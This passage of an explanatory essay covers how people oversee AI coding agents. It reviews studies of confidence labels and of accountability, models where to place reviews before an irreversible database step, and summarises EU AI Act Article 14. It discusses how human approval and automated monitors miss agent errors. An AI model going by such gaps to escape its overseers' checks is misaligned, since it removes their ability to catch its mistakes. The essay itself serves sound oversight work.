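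The main drawback is time, because a developer who writes her own version of the code before looking at the agent's gains little from having an agent. She can instead commit to something smaller, such as the result the code should give in one case. Suppose the shop lists an item at €100, sales tax is 20% and returning customers get a 10% discount. Before reading the agent's work, a reviewer looks up an old order, sees that the customer paid €120, and writes down that a returning customer should pay €108. When the agent's code charges €90, she knows something is wrong.

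This check works because the old order is raw evidence from outside the agent's work. Without it, a reviewer who also thought that stored prices included tax would have written down €90 and felt reassured when the code produced the same figure.

If there are two reviewers, the software should hide the first one's verdict until the second has recorded theirs. A rule requiring independent checks may not be enough, since almost none of the double checks at the children's hospital were independent.

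### Do confidence scores help?

Confidence scores could help an overseer decide which outputs to check closely. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, then saw advice from a simulated AI system and could change their answers. The advice was right half the time and was labeled as high, medium or low confidence.

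In eight puzzles, the confidence label was calibrated, so it was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. In seven other puzzles, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only two points. The misleading labels made people more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and much more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI system had the right one.

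The 20-point gain probably overstates what calibrated scores would do in practice. In the calibrated puzzles, high-confidence advice was always right, whereas advice with an ordinary calibrated score of 90% would be wrong one time in ten. The puzzles were also hard. People in a pilot test got about 26% of them right, little better than the 20% expected from guessing, so participants had little besides the label to help them judge the advice. The two conditions also used different puzzles, which may account for some of the gain.

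For a coding agent, confident mistakes are the greater danger. The agent at the online shop had no reason to doubt its assumption about tax, so it would probably have reported high confidence throughout. A team should therefore compare an agent's confidence scores with its record on each type of task before relying on the scores.

Other ways to draw attention to errors have similar limits. Fortune (2024) describes an Accenture experiment in which a tool highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI output. The heaviest highlighting helped people find more of these problems but slowed them down, and a lighter version seemed to be the best compromise. Highlighting can help only if it marks the right passages. Warnings take less work, but *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that their wording matters.

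### Making someone answer for the result

People might check more carefully if they expect to answer for their decisions. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants, who played employees checking AI-written material against known facts. In one experiment, a social media post claimed that a shop was open 24 hours a day when it closed in the evening. Some participants were responsible for thorough checks and had to justify their decisions to a manager, while others had to do only a basic check.

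Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent participants were more likely to accept wrong outputs. After controlling for complacency, feeling accountable had no significant direct effect on acceptance. The analyses used participants' ratings of how accountable they felt, not the instructions they had received. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, so the results don't establish that the instructions reduced errors.

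The later experiments suggest that accountability matters most when the task is complicated and people have other urgent work, because its link with complacency was strongest under those conditions. Complacency made people less willing to check AI output when their work was part of a team's, but not when they worked alone. This fits the case of the two law firms, where everyone could assume that someone else had checked the citations.

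What people are held accountable for may also matter. Complacent participants were more inclined to accept errors when their employer judged them on following procedure, but not when it judged them on results. That supports holding overseers responsible for outcomes. In a long chain, however, a bad outcome may appear months later and be hard to trace to one approval. Fear of blame could also lead people to reject good work, an effect these experiments didn't measure.

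### Where to put three reviews in a 20-step chain

Suppose the online shop's discount takes 20 steps, and the overseer has time for only three careful reviews. Step 1 is the plan. At step 12, the agent rewrites prices in the live database, and the shop can't restore the old ones. Step 20 is the release, which the shop can withdraw.

All the rates in this example are assumptions. Each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error. A review catches 80% of the errors present, but errors in the plan get harder to spot once the agent has built on them, so later reviews catch only 20% of those. Reviews at steps 12 and 20 take place before the agent changes the database or releases the code. For comparison, the first row of the table shows an overseer who quickly approves every step and catches 17% of errors, like Anthropic's testers early in a session.

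| Arrangement | Expected errors when the database changes | Chance that a plan error reaches customers | Expected errors at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval of all 20 steps | 0.50 | 4.2% | 0.83 |
| Reviews at steps 7, 14 and 20 | 0.35 | 2.6% | 0.10 |
| Reviews at steps 1, 12 and 20 | 0.12 | 0.6% | 0.11 |
| Three reviews at step 20 | 0.60 | 2.6% | 0.03 |

Evenly spaced reviews let about three times as many errors reach the database as reviews at steps 1, 12 and 20, but the two schedules do about equally well at release. Reviewing the plan also makes a mistake like the tax assumption much less likely to reach customers, provided the plan mentions it.

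Three reviews at the end let the fewest errors reach customers but come too late to protect the database. They would be the best choice only if an error in the database did less than about a sixth as much harm as an error at release. A tested backup could reduce the harm that far, because the shop could then undo step 12 and use its review elsewhere. Making a step reversible may therefore help more than reviewing it.

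The 0.03 figure also holds only if three reviews of the same work miss errors independently, which is unlikely. And the review at step 12 has to cover all 12 steps at once, so an 80% catch rate may be optimistic.

### Better support for people, or fewer decisions for them?

Passi and Singh want organizations to strengthen human judgement. They argue that an overseer can intervene in time only if she understands the system, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. Companies often provide approval prompts and stop buttons without meeting all these conditions. Passi and Singh ask companies that build agents to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They ask organizations that use agents to give overseers enough time and training, and to decide who can halt the work or demand a rerun. Otherwise the overseer may become a "moral crumple zone", a person who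 takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

Others prefer to let machines handle routine approvals. Anthropic has made its classifier the default in Claude Code, and *The End of Code Review* argues that agents should review agents' code. The best argument for this is that reflexive human approval adds very little to an automated check, as Anthropic's test suggests. Automated checks can also keep up with agents that write more code than anyone can read.

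These positions are closer than they seem, because Passi and Singh don't want people to watch agents continuously, and they agree that a person who reviews every action loses much of the benefit of having an agent. The harder cases are decisions that look routine but aren't. For example, using one fly to represent the whole group might take a single ordinary line of code. Neither a classifier that looks for dangerous commands nor a person who approves by reflex would catch it.

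The evidence favours automated checks for recognizable dangers, such as a command that deletes files. There is much less evidence on who should check an agent's choice of method. Passi and Singh base their recommendations on fieldwork and interviews, and nobody appears to have tested whether following them catches more errors. Anthropic's test is more direct, but it covered only dangerous commands. A team could compare the two approaches on its own work by planting the same errors under each and counting how many are missed.

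### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily, and intervene and override the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details depend on the system.

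The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation addresses the risk that both people miss the same error, but they may still make the same mistake if they look at the same misleading image.

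For other systems, the law relies more on awareness, which only partly helped the crews in Skitka's experiment. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could give them all the required information and controls without knowing how many errors they catch.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under the current text, it will cover the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, from 2 December 2027, and AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that delays in preparing technical standards and national procedures had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also relaxed a duty that matters for oversight. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take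 measures to support that knowledge.
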